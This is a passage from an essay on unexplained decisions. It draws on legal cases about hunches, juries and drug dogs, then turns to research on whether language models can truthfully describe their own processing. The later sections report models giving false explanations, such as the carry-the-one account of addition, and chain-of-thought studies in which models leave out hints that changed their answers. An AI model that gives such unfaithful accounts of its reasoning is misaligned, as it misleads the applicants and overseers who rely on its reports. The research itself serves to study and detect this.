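Two people also examined texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria. They could often name what these texts had in common, such as clarity, a twist or a new idea, but struggled to describe it further. So a missing word wasn't the main problem. Applying the word "novel", for example, requires knowing what other people have already written.

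The gap was smallest where experts selected a few winners and largest where crowds voted, and it tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, because a group's norms may change too often to write down. An institution that decides only by criteria it can state may therefore decide differently from the people whose judgment it wanted to reproduce. When the full model and the criteria model disagreed about which paper would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Cordasco and Véliz's hiring firm faces the same choice between criteria applicants can check and judgments that may be better.

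### Numbers that may mean nothing

So far there has been something to put into words, but Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider whether there always is. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit scored her at 550. The network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Lucie points to a unit in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole assesses her.

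The bank could be right, but it should give Lucie an argument, because it accepts that 550 means something. Cappelen and Dever hold that what a system's states mean depends partly on things outside the system. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors, and this history helps to make 550 a credit score. With different training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliation. On this view, Lucie would need to study both the arithmetic and how the unit's output relates to facts about applicants to learn whether 13,483 has a meaning.

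A similar dispute exists about people. The linguist Noam Chomsky credits children with tacit knowledge of universal principles of grammar. According to Malik, the philosopher Thomas Nagel replies that children have only a capacity to learn languages, and that this may be an automatic process like digestion. The principles are so abstract that speakers wouldn't recognise them as their own even if somebody stated them. If Nagel is right, a linguist who writes them down is describing how children work rather than what they know.

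A number can affect the result even if it has no meaning. Lucie's bank could change 13,483 to zero, rerun the rest of the calculation and see whether her score rises. The bank would then know whether the unit lowered her score, but it still would not have a consideration that counted against her and that she could dispute.

### Which obstacles might last

The most hopeful cases are things that nobody has yet stated or named, because someone may find the words, as Biederman and Shiffrar did, or coin new terms, including terms for what a machine detects. But a new term helps only those who have learned to apply it. Polanyi observes that definitions of things in the world always end with someone pointing at examples, and that the learner has to work out what the examples share. A refused applicant might therefore need to be taught the term through examples before she could understand the reason.

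A decision-maker that can't report its own reasons may never be able to, but often this needn't matter. The points formula will never output its own reasons, but the bank's analyst can give the applicant the explanation she needs. The limitation matters more if she is owed the decision-maker's own account, or if the decision-maker is a person whose reasons nobody else can check.

The loss of detail in short statements is more likely to be permanent, because 150,000 connections may not follow any pattern that fits on a page. How much this matters depends on the reader and the purpose. A specialist can take in more than an applicant can, and the applicant may need only one true sentence about her debts to correct a mistake. It is also hard to know in advance which skills are too complicated to describe briefly. For decades chick sexing seemed to take years to learn, but much of the visual part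 fitted on one sheet.

If part of a network has no content, a better vocabulary won't help put it into words. But the claim that it has no content is the hardest of the five to prove, because a search that finds no meaning in a unit gives the same result whether there is none or the researchers missed it. So Lucie has no reason to accept the bank's answer until the bank has seriously looked for meaning.

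## How institutions treat human judgment given without reasons

Courts dealt with judgments that nobody could explain long before neural networks existed. Police officers act on a feeling about a stranger, and juries reach verdicts without saying why. Courts accept some of these judgments and reject others. The stakes don't explain the difference, since a jury can convict someone of murder without giving reasons.

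In "Giving Reasons", an article from the mid-1990s, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained that giving a reason can commit a decision-maker in later cases, because a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she was refused because she has been in her job for less than a year. That reason applies to everyone who has been in a job for less than a year, so the officer is now committed, at least provisionally, to refusing the next such applicant too or saying what makes him different. Refusing her without giving a reason would not have created that commitment.

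Because a reason is general, other people can use it to review the decision. A supervisor can look for people with less than a year in their jobs who did get a loan. Without the reason, she could still compare files, but they would differ in dozens of ways, and she wouldn't know which difference was supposed to matter. However, giving a reason may also commit the officer to a rule that works badly in a case nobody foresaw. That helps explain why some legal decisions come without reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually gives none when it declines to hear an appeal.

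### A hunch in Cleveland

In October 1963 Martin McFadden, a detective in Cleveland, noticed two men on a street corner. He had patrolled the area for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30 years. He couldn't say afterwards exactly why he had first noticed the men, only that they "didn't look right to me at the time". He watched as each man repeatedly walked past the same shop window, looked in, and went back to talk to the other. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery. He stopped them, patted down one of them, John Terry, and found a pistol.

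In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that police may stop and frisk someone on less evidence than an arrest requires. But the officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion. The Court upheld the search by eight votes to one because, according to a City University of New York summary, the officer, McFadden, had acted on more than a "hunch".

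McFadden couldn't put his first impression into words, but the judges didn't make him explain it, because he needed no justification for watching people in a public street. He did have to justify the search, and the men's repeated trips to the window were enough. The test is objective and asks whether the facts would lead a reasonably careful person to think the search appropriate. The officer therefore has to supply a normative reason, and whether it was also his motivating reason matters much less. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the same court held that police who have good grounds to stop a driver for a traffic offence may do so even if their real motive is something else. If banks had to meet only this kind of test, a bank could look through an applicant's file for facts that support a refusal, whatever its model had relied on.

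### Reasons for striking a juror

Lawyers' real motives matter when they choose a jury. In American trials, each side may strike some potential jurors without giving a reason. These *peremptory challenges* let lawyers act on instinct, and some prosecutors used them to keep Black people off juries. In 100 felony trials in Dallas County, Texas, in 1983 and 1984, prosecutors struck 405 of 467 eligible Black jurors. Justice Thurgood Marshall gave these figures in a separate opinion in *Batson v. Kentucky*, the 1986 US Supreme Court case that restricted the practice.

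Under *Batson*, once a defendant points to signs of racial bias in the prosecutor's removal of jurors, the prosecutor "must articulate a neutral explanation" related to the case. The explanation need not be strong enough for a judge to dismiss the juror on that ground. But the prosecutor cannot simply deny a racist motive, claim good faith, or rely on an "intuitive judgment" that Black jurors would favour a Black defendant.

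Marshall agreed with the ruling but doubted that it would end the discrimination, because "[a]ny prosecutor can easily assert facially neutral reasons". In earlier cases prosecutors had said that a juror had a son about the defendant's age, or "never cracked a smile". Marshall thought a prosecutor might even believe such a reason, and sincerely find a Black juror "sullen" but not a white juror who behaved identically. He would have abolished peremptory challenges.

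Experiments by the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton, summarised in Sommers's *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (2007), support these doubts. College students, law students and experienced lawyers played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. One potential juror was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and another knew little about science and distrusted statistics. Participants were more likely to strike either juror when the profile described that juror as Black. They said familiarity with police misconduct worried them most when the journalist was Black, but attitudes to science became the bigger concern when the other juror was. They almost never mentioned race. *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* reports that 96% of participants gave one of these two traits as their main justification.

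These explanations are hard to fault individually. Sommers and Norton could detect the influence of race only because they varied it, kept the rest of the profile the same, and compared many people's answers. Sommers argues that data from many judgments are the best way to find bias, but courts mostly focus on the single decision in dispute. In this respect a model is easier to check than a lawyer, because a bank can rerun the model with one fact changed, while a judge can't rerun a prosecutor's decision with a white juror in the same seat.

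Even a reason that is easy to invent gives the other side something to test. The US Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) concerned a Mississippi prosecutor who struck four of the five Black potential jurors in a death-penalty trial. The prosecutor said that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violence, and the fourth was, like the defendant, a young, unmarried father. The trial judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the defence must have a chance to argue that such reasons "were not the actual reasons".

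Defence lawyers usually do this by looking for white jurors who fit the same reason but whom the prosecutor kept. The method works because reasons are general, as Schauer described, so a reason like "has a violent brother" applies to every juror who has one. It works much less well against a reason like "never cracked a smile", because court records are unlikely to show who else didn't smile.

### Twelve people who answer yes or no

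In January 2004 a jury in Liège convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a senior Belgian politician and trying to murder the politician's partner. Taxquet had stood trial with seven other people for more than two months. At the end, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, four of them about Taxquet. The jury answered "yes" to all four without giving reasons, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

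In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't require jurors to give reasons. Professional judges must state their grounds clearly, but a country may let lay jurors reach a verdict without stating any. The accused and the public still "must be able to understand the verdict". Safeguards can make that possible, such as the presiding judge's guidance on the law and the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and a right of appeal.

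Taxquet had too few of these safeguards, so the Court found that his trial was unfair. The four questions used the same wording for every defendant and mentioned no specific circumstances. He couldn't tell which evidence had persuaded the jury, what part it thought he had played, or why it had found the killing premeditated. Belgian law also gave him no ordinary appeal. The Court contrasted his case with that of Maurice Papon in France, whose jury had answered 768 questions. Papon's jurors gave no reasons either, but their answers to so many precise questions from the judge showed in some detail what they had found.

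It is unclear how much a defendant understands in this way. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), a jury had convicted a mother of killing her five children. *EIT:n suuri jaosto* (2016), a notice from the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto), reports that medical experts had concluded she was not criminally responsible. The jury found that she was, and gave no reasons. The European Court found no violation, by ten votes to seven. It held that the procedure had let her understand the conviction, partly because the investigation had focused from the start on her history, character and state of mind, as summarised in ECHRCaseLaw's *Conduct of proceedings enabled the defendant to understand*. She could tell from this what the jury had to decide, but she could only guess, from what the jurors had heard, why they had rejected the experts' conclusion.

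Some countries attach reasons to jury verdicts. In Belgium's assize courts, judges and jurors must now write down the main reasons for a conviction together. In Norway, judges have to explain a conviction in exceptional cases, without the jurors' help. In a separate opinion in *Taxquet*, Judge Sverre Erik Jebens questioned whether the Norwegian judges' reasons reflect the jurors' views, since the judges took no part in the deliberations.

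In *Taxquet*, Belgium defended jury verdicts given without reasons by arguing that jurors get their legitimacy from the people they represent. Ireland argued that secrecy lets jurors speak frankly, and that a duty to give reasons would change the nature of jury trial. None of the governments that defended these verdicts relied on evidence that juries usually get the answer right.

### A dog's alert

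In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and refused to allow a search, so Wheetley led his drug-detection dog, Aldo, round the truck. Aldo signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 loose pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, and Aldo signalled again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

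Florida's supreme court held that a drug-detection dog's alert couldn't justify a search unless the police produced, among other things, records of how often the dog had been wrong on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that a court can presume an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled tests, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. Aldo, the dog in the case, had completed a 120-hour course and a 40-hour refresher. His handler, Officer Wheetley, also trained with him for four hours a week, hiding drugs in some vehicles or buildings and leaving others empty.

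The presumption holds only until the defence produces evidence against it. A defendant can cross-examine the handler, call experts, argue that the tests were too easy, or show that the handler cued the dog. Harris's lawyer hadn't challenged Aldo's training at the original hearing, so the judges refused to consider the doubts Harris raised later.

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, preferred a drug dog's test results to its patrol records because nobody on patrol knows whether the dog is right. If a dog misses hidden drugs, the officer usually doesn't search and never finds out. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier.

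Test results have weaknesses too. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that nobody seems to regulate or standardise the training and testing of drug dogs, and Bambauer (2013) warns that dogs can pick up subtle cues from their handlers. Even an accurate test is weaker evidence about any one driver than it appears. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 trucks carry drugs, and that a dog alerts to 90% of those trucks and 5% of the rest. The dog will alert to 18 trucks with drugs and 49 without, so nearly three in four alerts will be wrong.

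McFadden may have been as good at spotting thieves as Aldo was at smelling drugs, but nobody had measured how good he was. A handler can test a dog by hiding drugs in a car, but testing a detective fairly on real criminals and innocent passers-by is much harder. Unlike a dog, McFadden could also say what he had seen, so asking him to explain himself produced useful information.

Testing can't be the whole explanation, because nobody tests juries like this. With both the dog and the jury, something other than the decision-maker's word limits or checks the judgment, and the defendant can find out about that check and challenge it. These checks include the dog's training record, the questions put to the jury, the judge's directions and any appeal. McFadden and the Mississippi prosecutor were not subject to any comparable check, so a court had little to examine except their stated reasons. Tradition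 probably matters too. Ireland pointed out in *Taxquet* that jury trial is centuries older than the Convention, and judges might be less patient with a new institution that worked the same way.

Abiri proposes similar substitutes for AI decisions that nobody can explain individually. Institutions would publish stable principles on what a model is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons after serious decisions, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. But if nobody knows why the model produced a result, an honest letter can give only the institution's reasons for relying on it.

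### Algorithms that name suspects

Police can also apply machine learning to government records to pick out people who are likely to be involved in crime. Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, points out that witnesses and databases have always supplied facts, but such an algorithm also judges whether the facts add up to suspicion, which only humans used to do. Rich considers the drug dog as a model for how courts might treat these algorithms, since both give an officer a signal without explaining it. But Rich finds existing legal doctrine inadequate for the new tools and looks outside the courts for ways to ensure their accuracy.

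A crime-prediction algorithm is harder to test than Aldo. Wheetley could plant drugs for Aldo to find, but developers cannot set up a similar test with criminals, so they have to check the algorithm mainly against records of what police found. Those records have the same fault as the patrol records that Kagan distrusted, because a mistake stays hidden if the algorithm passes over someone and the police never investigate. Aldo's alert also indicates only that a particular smell is present at a particular door, whereas the algorithm gives a likelihood about a person, based on what people with similar records have done.

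According to *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, courts have consistently found that statistical evidence from humans is not specific enough to the individual to justify a search. If a survey showed that 60% of cars leaving a certain car park at night contained drugs, police still couldn't search the next car out on that basis alone. The article argues that more accurate AI predictions will tempt police to rely on such evidence, so courts need to reconsider the issue.

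Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in "Plausible Cause" (2017) that accuracy alone should never be enough to justify a search. On this view, police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. In the past, an officer with a good explanation usually had a good chance of being right, so nobody had to choose between explanation and accuracy. But suppose an algorithm picks out houses that contain drugs and is right eight times in ten, and nobody can say how it does so. A judge asked to approve the search can't consider whether the facts have an innocent explanation, or whether the algorithm relied on something the police should not use.

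Andrew Selbst replied to Brennan-Marquez in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017). He reads Brennan-Marquez as treating explanation as uniquely human, so that machines that produce numbers can't provide it. Selbst agrees that nobody should trust machines blindly but thinks Brennan-Marquez rejects them too easily.

*Florida v. Harris* is a problem for Brennan-Marquez, because nine judges accepted an alert from an animal that can't explain anything. A defender could answer that people can supply the explanation, which is that dogs can smell drugs, so an alert suggests that drugs are or recently were in the truck. Kagan explained in this way why Aldo had alerted twice when Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Harris regularly cooked and used methamphetamine, so he had probably left its smell on the door handle. That may well be what happened, but the same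 account made it very hard for Harris to show that Aldo had been wrong. A plausible explanation can therefore also lead people to dismiss evidence that a tool is unreliable.

### The double-standard argument

Courts accept unexplained verdicts from juries, so it may seem unfair to reject an unexplained score from a model. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue along these lines in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They would hold AI to the standard that judges meet, and they think that demanding an account of a model's inner workings asks for a transparency that no human provides. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) similarly criticizes lawyers, whose first instinct is to accept human explanations and reject comparable ones about AI. It calls the certainty that human explanations seem to offer "a false certainty".

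The court cases support part of this argument. Nobody made McFadden account for his first impression or examined the jurors' private reasoning, but the courts still required facts that would justify the search, or a trial whose structure made the verdict understandable. A fair comparison would therefore include the checks around both the model and the human. A bank that wants its model trusted like a jury, but offers no equivalent of the judge's questions or an appeal, is asking for the same trust without the same checks.

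In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a stricter standard for algorithms than for people in some situations, such as automated transport. One reason to agree is that people can take a machine apart and rebuild it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, "the car failed to detect her" may be as good an explanation as a human driver could give. But the engineers need to know which component failed, because they have to repair every other car running the same software.

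Peters (2023) offers a different reply to Zerilli and colleagues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. When people give a reason for a decision, they often act in line with it afterward. A manager who says she promoted someone for punctuality will probably pay more attention to punctuality next time, if only to avoid looking hypocritical. Her stated reason therefore helps others predict what she will do, even if it poorly described her motive at the time. Peters argues that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, and that their explanations can mislead people who assume the systems do.

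Some evidence supports the part of this claim about people. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, a 2014 follow-up by the researchers who discovered choice blindness, found that people who accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to choose that face later. Their false belief about what they had chosen helped shape their later preference. But people can't be relied on to apply their own stated reasons evenly, which is why lawyers in cases like *Pitchford* need to compare jurors.

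Peters's claim about AI clearly holds for a tool like LIME, because producing LIME's simple formula does not change how the model will handle the next applicant.

Current language models are a harder case, because the text a model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Suppose a model works through 50 loan files in one session and writes in the first that debts above 40% of income are too high. That sentence can still be in its input when it reaches the tenth file, and may make it more likely to apply the same limit. But writing the sentence doesn't change the model's weights. A new session starts without the sentence unless the software saves it and supplies it again, and another copy of the model working on other files at the same time doesn't receive it. If the language model was only describing a separate scoring model, the sentence doesn't affect that scoring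 model either.

A bank could fill this gap by saving every reason, giving the list to the model at the start of each session, and checking whether later decisions follow it. That would greatly weaken Peters's objection, at least for predicting what the bank will do. People would mostly rely on the bank to keep its word, much as Pitchford needed a court to hold the prosecutor to the stated reasons.

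Such a system would do little for someone the bank has already refused. A loan officer who makes up a reason for a refusal and then follows it in later decisions has still given the first applicant a false reason.

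## What a language model can say about its own processing

A language model that explains a refusal may be doing what that loan officer did. But researchers can look inside a model and compare its explanation with the calculation behind the decision, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Most of their tests check whether the model's explanation of its own processing is true. More recently, some researchers have begun to study which of its internal states a model could describe at all.

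### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025) reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the researchers used "attribution graphs" to trace the steps between a prompt and the model's response. In one prompt, they asked the model to add 36 and 59.

The model reached 95 by doing two calculations at once. One part of the network roughly estimated the total. Another worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range with the right last digit. But when a user asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

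That description is a good justification for the answer, because anyone who follows it will also get 95, but it is a false explanation of what the model did. The model probably gives it because people who write about addition nearly always describe carrying the one, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that would sound plausible to an onlooker.

This does no harm when a model is explaining a sum. But suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are high and her job is new, because those are standard reasons in lending manuals. She could disprove both claims without addressing whatever led to the recommendation.

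The addition case covers one kind of task in one model, so it can't show how often such mismatches occur. The model also wrote its account after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and so could be the working that produces it.

### The hint test

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. Then they repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now picks B, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should report that. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of these changed answers for which the chain of thought reports the hint's influence.

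Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail were not evidence of faithfulness. After further training with rewards that led models to exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

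Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and changed their answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

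DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% for faithfulness in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's, so higher scores in the later study are weak evidence that models have become more faithful. Young's study used more explicit hints and looser grading, and the company that served the model may have updated it. Comparing models within Young's study is safer, and there the newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than the older one.

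The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer before. If a bank's branch manager has written "I'd turn this one down" in a loan applicant's file, the note resembles the professor's opinion, and the model may follow it but give the applicant's debts as the reason, without mentioning the note.

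The applicant may not see the chain of thought, because a bank would normally send her only the final answer. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler possibility is that a short final answer leaves out most of the working, including the hint. Either way, the applicant gets a less complete explanation than the one the bank could have kept on file.

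### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

These percentages depend heavily on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same 10,276 cases to three automatic graders. A program that looked for telltale phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the program missed raised the figure to 82.6%. The third grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint and classified 69.7% as faithful.

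The graders disagreed most about cases where the hint was a professor's view. The program and its panel counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. For example, a chain of thought might mention the professor's view, work through the chemistry, and give the chemistry as the reason for choosing B, even though the model would have chosen C without the professor's view. The phrase-finder would pass it because it mentions the hint. The choice of grader also changes which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the program and panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

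A deeper problem with the test is that a chain of thought might be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any account of a process leaves things out. The professor's opinion may have led the model to consider B first, and the chemistry it then wrote down may really have been why it chose B. Its account would be incomplete, but every step in it would be true. The defenders of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar point about the stocking that felt softest.

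This is a good reason not to read a 25% faithfulness rate as "75% of the reasoning is made up", but it helps the applicant less. If the branch manager's note tipped the decision, she would have got the loan without it, so she would want to challenge the note. She can't do that if the explanation leaves the note out, even if every step it lists is true. A bank could run the hint test on its own system by adding or removing such a note, or changing the postcode, and checking whether the explanation changes when the decision does.

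A more direct way to find out whether the written steps matter is to tamper with them. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Where the answer hardly changed, the model had evidently worked it out somewhere other than in the written steps.

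*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that reasoning happens mainly in a model's activations, and that the text the model writes shows only part of it. Some of that evidence comes from probes, which are simple programs trained to detect one chosen fact in the activations. Probes can sometimes predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some models answer more accurately, by up to 13 percentage points, when researchers insert meaningless filler, such as a list of animals, before the answer.

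Wang makes an exception for systems in which the written steps have to produce the result. A bank could have a language model turn its lending policy and an applicant's file into a short program, then have an ordinary computer run the program to get the decision. The program's steps would be the ones that produced the decision, but they would not explain how the model chose to write the program.

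### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. A model trained with a method called COCONUT reads its final activation back in as input instead of turning it into a token first, so it can take several steps without choosing a word. A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress its own written steps into a fixed number of wordless ones. Developers like the idea because an activation can hold more information than a single word, and because writing out every step is slow.

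When a model's intermediate steps are not in words, there is no chain of thought to check, but researchers can still test whether the model uses those steps to reach its answer. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained small models on puzzles solved by following links, such as "Every A is a B, and every B is a C. Is this A a C or a D?" They then edited one link so that the other answer became correct, since a model that follows the links should change its answer.

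As COCONUT training replaced more written steps with wordless ones over ten rounds, the model's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Of the puzzles it got right, the share where it also followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the best version of each model, this share was about 17% for COCONUT, 4% for CODI and 73% for a model that wrote out its steps. Replacing the wordless steps with random noise also made less and less difference to the answers. The model therefore seems to have learned a shortcut that made little use of those steps.

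On school maths problems with open-ended answers, the trend reversed, and noise did more damage as training went on. The models were also tiny by current standards. But the result is a warning for anyone who hopes to read such steps, because even a perfect translation of a wordless step would not explain an answer that the step didn't influence.

A probe can detect a fact in an activation only if somebody thought to look for that fact. To translate an activation into words without first guessing what it holds, researchers need a method that starts from the model's whole vocabulary.

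### A word list for an activation

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a method for finding the internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so at the time. They call these states *verbalizable* and the method the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates the activation. If someone changes the activation slightly at an early layer, the change carries through to the last layer, where it makes some words likelier and others less likely. A *Jacobian* is a table of such effects. It records how much each number at the last layer moves when each number at the earlier layer goes up a little. The lens uses the average of many Jacobians:

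J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h(final, t′) is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian, and E means the average over all these positions in a thousand sample texts. To read an activation h, the researchers then calculate:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

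The researchers multiply the activation by the averaged table, rescale the result (norm), and multiply that by W, the model's table for turning its last layer into a score for every token. Softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares rank the whole vocabulary, and the researchers read the top of the list.

The lens uses an average to screen out coincidences. Suppose one small change to an activation raises the score of the word "debt" by 4 in a text about loans, by 2 in a news report and by 0 in a recipe. The average is 2, so this change generally pushes the model towards "debt". Another change raises the score by 6 in the loan text but lowers it by 3 in each of the others. It favours "debt" in only one setting and its average is 0, so the lens does not pick it up.

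Each token has its own direction, a pattern of change in the activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers found that about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the model's middle layers. They define the *J-space* as every pattern that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind that matches it most closely, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

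In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers studied most, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, a measure of how much they differ from one another. Words might still capture more than a tenth of the model's reasoning, because variance measures size, and a small part of an activation can decide an answer while a large part does routine work such as keeping track of grammar.

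The team's experiments show how strongly that small part can affect the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high on the lens's list. When they removed the soccer direction and added an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also built a fuller representation of each concept by a method that doesn't use the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a part outside. Swapping the part inside for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the J-space.

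The J-space also affects answers that don't mention its contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model writes "8" without writing "spider". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model wrote "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. If a loan model worked like this, a bank could find a step that appears nowhere in the model's text and test whether it affected the result.

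### Writing in Spanish and naming it

The swap did not affect other tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. In a separate test, they used passages with fixed-width lines and replaced any number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
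|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language partway through? (It does, into French) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue a text with lines of fixed width | Breaks the line in about the right place | Breaks it in the same place |
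| State the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

To continue a passage in Spanish, the model must register in some form that the passage is in Spanish, but it doesn't do this with the state it would use to name the language. The word "Spanish" appeared on the lens's list about equally often in all four language tasks, but it affected the answer in only two of them. So a word on the list may not have affected what the model did. Anyone who used the lens to explain a decision would also have to make the swap, or risk telling the applicant about a consideration that was present in the model but didn't affect the decision.

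The line lengths are different. When the model is only continuing the text, it breaks lines correctly without any numbers appearing on the list. When a question requires the number, even just to give its first letter, numbers appear on the list and the answer depends on them. The model can therefore put some information into a form it can report, even if it normally uses that information without doing so. More generally, a model may easily put a state into words during one task even if it isn't disposed to do so during another.

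But the model's answer of 46 describes the text, not how the model decided to break the line. Similarly, in the addition case, the model could correctly state the numbers and the total but not the method. This gap matters a good deal to an applicant. A model might correctly report that her debts are 45% of her income because it has access to that figure, but its recommendation may have used the figure through a different process, or not used it at all.

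People can put into words some of the processing that happens outside the J-space. Researchers already knew that models keep track of line length, and they can describe this in plain English even when the model can't, because its reportable states contain no trace of it. The team found that the features lying mostly outside the J-space were dominated by low-level matters such as syntax and bookkeeping. Someone could describe many of those too, though a refused applicant would rarely care about them.

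### What survives without the word directions

The researchers suppressed the J-space to see how much of the model's work depends on it. At every token, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. They then tested the model on 14 tasks.

Even the strongest version of this treatment hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text is positive or negative, pick the odd one out, or find an answer in a passage. Its scores on questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then write down what it would otherwise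 have had to keep in its activations.

This experiment removed ten J-space directions. About 25 are usually active, so some remained, and the tasks the model could still do may rely on them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates what was removed when it describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely.

Still, the tasks that survived should worry a bank, because sorting loan applications into "accept" and "refuse" looks more like judging whether a review is positive than like working out how many legs a spider has. Nobody tested loan decisions, and a difficult application may well need several steps. But if a model can sort applications by well-practised associations that bypass its reportable states, it may have no access to its reasons. If asked for them, it would presumably still write an answer, since it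 stays fluent.

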